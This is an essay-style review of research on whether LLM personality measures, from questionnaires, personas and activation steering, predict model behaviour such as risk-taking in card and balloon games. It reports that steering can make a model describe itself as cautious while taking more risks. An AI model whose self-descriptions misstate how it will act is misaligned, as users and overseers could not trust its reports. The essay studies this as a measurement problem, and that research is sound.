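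*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* claims to reduce variation across prompts, not to give correct absolute values, and warns that the neutral activation may not lie near the line. Its theoretical analysis assumes that trait scores change almost linearly with small movements in activation space, so the analysis can't serve as evidence for that assumption. The researchers also seem to have softened their description of what they measure, from "personality traits" in the preprint's abstract to "personality-related tendencies" in the abstract published in July 2026.

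#### Prediction of behaviour

Han and colleagues tested whether models' self-reported traits predict their behavior. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models tasks that psychologists had linked to personality in people. In a card game, the model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, with gains for good cards and losses for bad ones. Other tasks measured stereotyping, how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, how consistent that confidence was when the model reconsidered, and whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

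Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The share was somewhat higher for the largest models, at 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, the only model clearly above chance.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they measure variation within each model, while the human findings compare different people. Han and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each model, using repeated runs with different system prompts and randomness settings. This resembles giving one woman a questionnaire 27 times and checking whether she gambles more on the days when her extraversion score is slightly higher. If she has a steady personality, most of the variation in her scores is noise and should not predict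 her gambling.

Han and colleagues' persona experiment avoids this problem by changing the trait on purpose. They told the models to be agreeable or self-controlled, then tested whether they could detect the persona from the models' scores. Self-reported agreeableness strongly predicted the agreeable persona (regression coefficients of about 3.6 to 4.4), but yielding to the user barely did (−0.05 to 0.32). Behavior in the card game did not reliably predict the self-controlled persona either. The personas changed how the models described themselves much more than how they behaved. All 12 were non-reasoning models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may behave differently.

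A persona prompt may affect the network less during a questionnaire than during a card game, or vice versa, because the two texts are very different. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, avoided this problem by steering. They added the same direction at the same strength while four small models either answered questionnaires or made risky choices. The models made these choices in the card game and in a task where each pump of a balloon earns more but risks bursting it.

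They built the directions from four kinds of material: instructions to take risks in a particular task, the model's own choices in the task, descriptions of people who like risk, and Big Five profiles that never mention risk. As a control, they steered with random directions and used the spread of those effects as their unit. They counted an effect if it went the intended way and was at least 3.5 units from the average random effect.

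| Source of the direction | Effects on choices | Effects on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 tests | Median of 1.8 units, too small to count |
| Instructions for the task | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Directions built from trait descriptions, the closest to the vectors behind personality axes, changed what the models reported about themselves but not their choices, even at higher strengths. One of these directions used Anthropic's method of averaging activations over the model's own in-character responses, so recording activations at the end of the prompt does not fully explain why their choices did not change.

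Task instructions seemed to affect both, but part of this effect came from incidental cues in their wording. For example, "Flip as many cards as possible" also implies a preference for large numbers. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed 12 directions for these cues, only 32 per cent of the effect on choices remained, compared with 74 per cent for directions built from the model's own choices.

The directions for choices and for self-report were nearly perpendicular, so the researchers could combine them freely. Adding both directions moved choices and self-report the same way in 91 per cent of cases. Adding the choice direction while subtracting the self-report direction moved choices and self-report in opposite ways in 77 per cent of cases, so that a model described itself as cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse.

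When the researchers built the direction for choices from one task and tested it on the other, it kept only 7 per cent of its effect, so we can't conclude that it is the model's real appetite for risk. It is closer to a disposition to turn over cards than to a disposition to take risks. People's risk-taking also varies between domains, and a general factor explains only part of it, but the models' choices show hardly any general factor.

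The study covers one trait, four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and single decisions. Earlier experiments showed that trait vectors can have large effects on open-ended answers, and chat models mostly write. An axis may therefore predict the tone of an email quite well but fail to predict whether the model would gamble the user's savings.

#### Separation from other traits

A measure of risk-taking should measure risk-taking specifically, not something broader. Kocielnik and colleagues removed from the "risk-taking person" directions everything they shared with the Big Five profiles and the task instructions. This left only 7 per cent of the directions' effect on self-report. Removing only what they shared with one of the two left an average of 72 per cent. Almost all of the effect could therefore be obtained from the profiles and instructions together, even though the profiles never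 mention risk.

The five traits in the PVNI table raise a similar doubt. The methods disagree about the values, but all put openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness above extraversion, and neuroticism last. They may be measuring the same five traits, or they may all be measuring a preference for sounding good, since models trained to please people tend to describe themselves in socially desirable terms. Five scores from one model can't distinguish these explanations. A better test would measure several traits by several methods in many models, and check whether two measures of the same trait agree more than two measures of different traits.

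Some overlap between trait directions is acceptable, because human traits are correlated too. It becomes a problem when one direction could replace another, as "calm" could nearly replace "dependable" in the steering experiments described earlier.

### A real map without a personality

A defender of personality axes can drop the claim that they measure the model's own personality and keep most of what makes them interesting. By analogy, a casting director's sense of character is real even if she doesn't have the traits she recognizes in others. It guides her decisions and helps her predict how an audience will react, and other people can check it against their own.

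The model's map of traits agrees with millions of human ratings that the network was not trained to reproduce, and it can be useful without further assumptions about minds. Geng and colleagues see the axes as a coordinate system for comparing the character a text conveys with human impressions, without asking the model to describe itself. On this view, the construct is the shared impression of a trait, and an axis corresponds to what a reader has in mind when she calls a character agreeable.

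This reply seems right to me for axes built from prompted performances. If we accept it, though, we can't infer what a model will do from its position on an axis, which is the inference people most often want to make. A developer who sees a low score for risk-taking has learned how the model sounds, but still needs to test its choices.

An axis may come closer to a human trait when training has built that trait into the model. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices also began describing themselves as risk-seeking, without being trained on such descriptions, so behaviour and self-report changed together. Researchers could fine-tune 100 copies of one model on a card game that involves risk, each towards a different level of risk-taking. The copies would stand in for individuals, so the variation would be between systems rather than between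 performances. The risk axis would be measuring something much closer to a human trait if a copy's position on it during ordinary conversation predicted how far the copy pumped the balloon in a separate risk-taking task, and did so better than its position on the agreeable-to-antagonistic axis.
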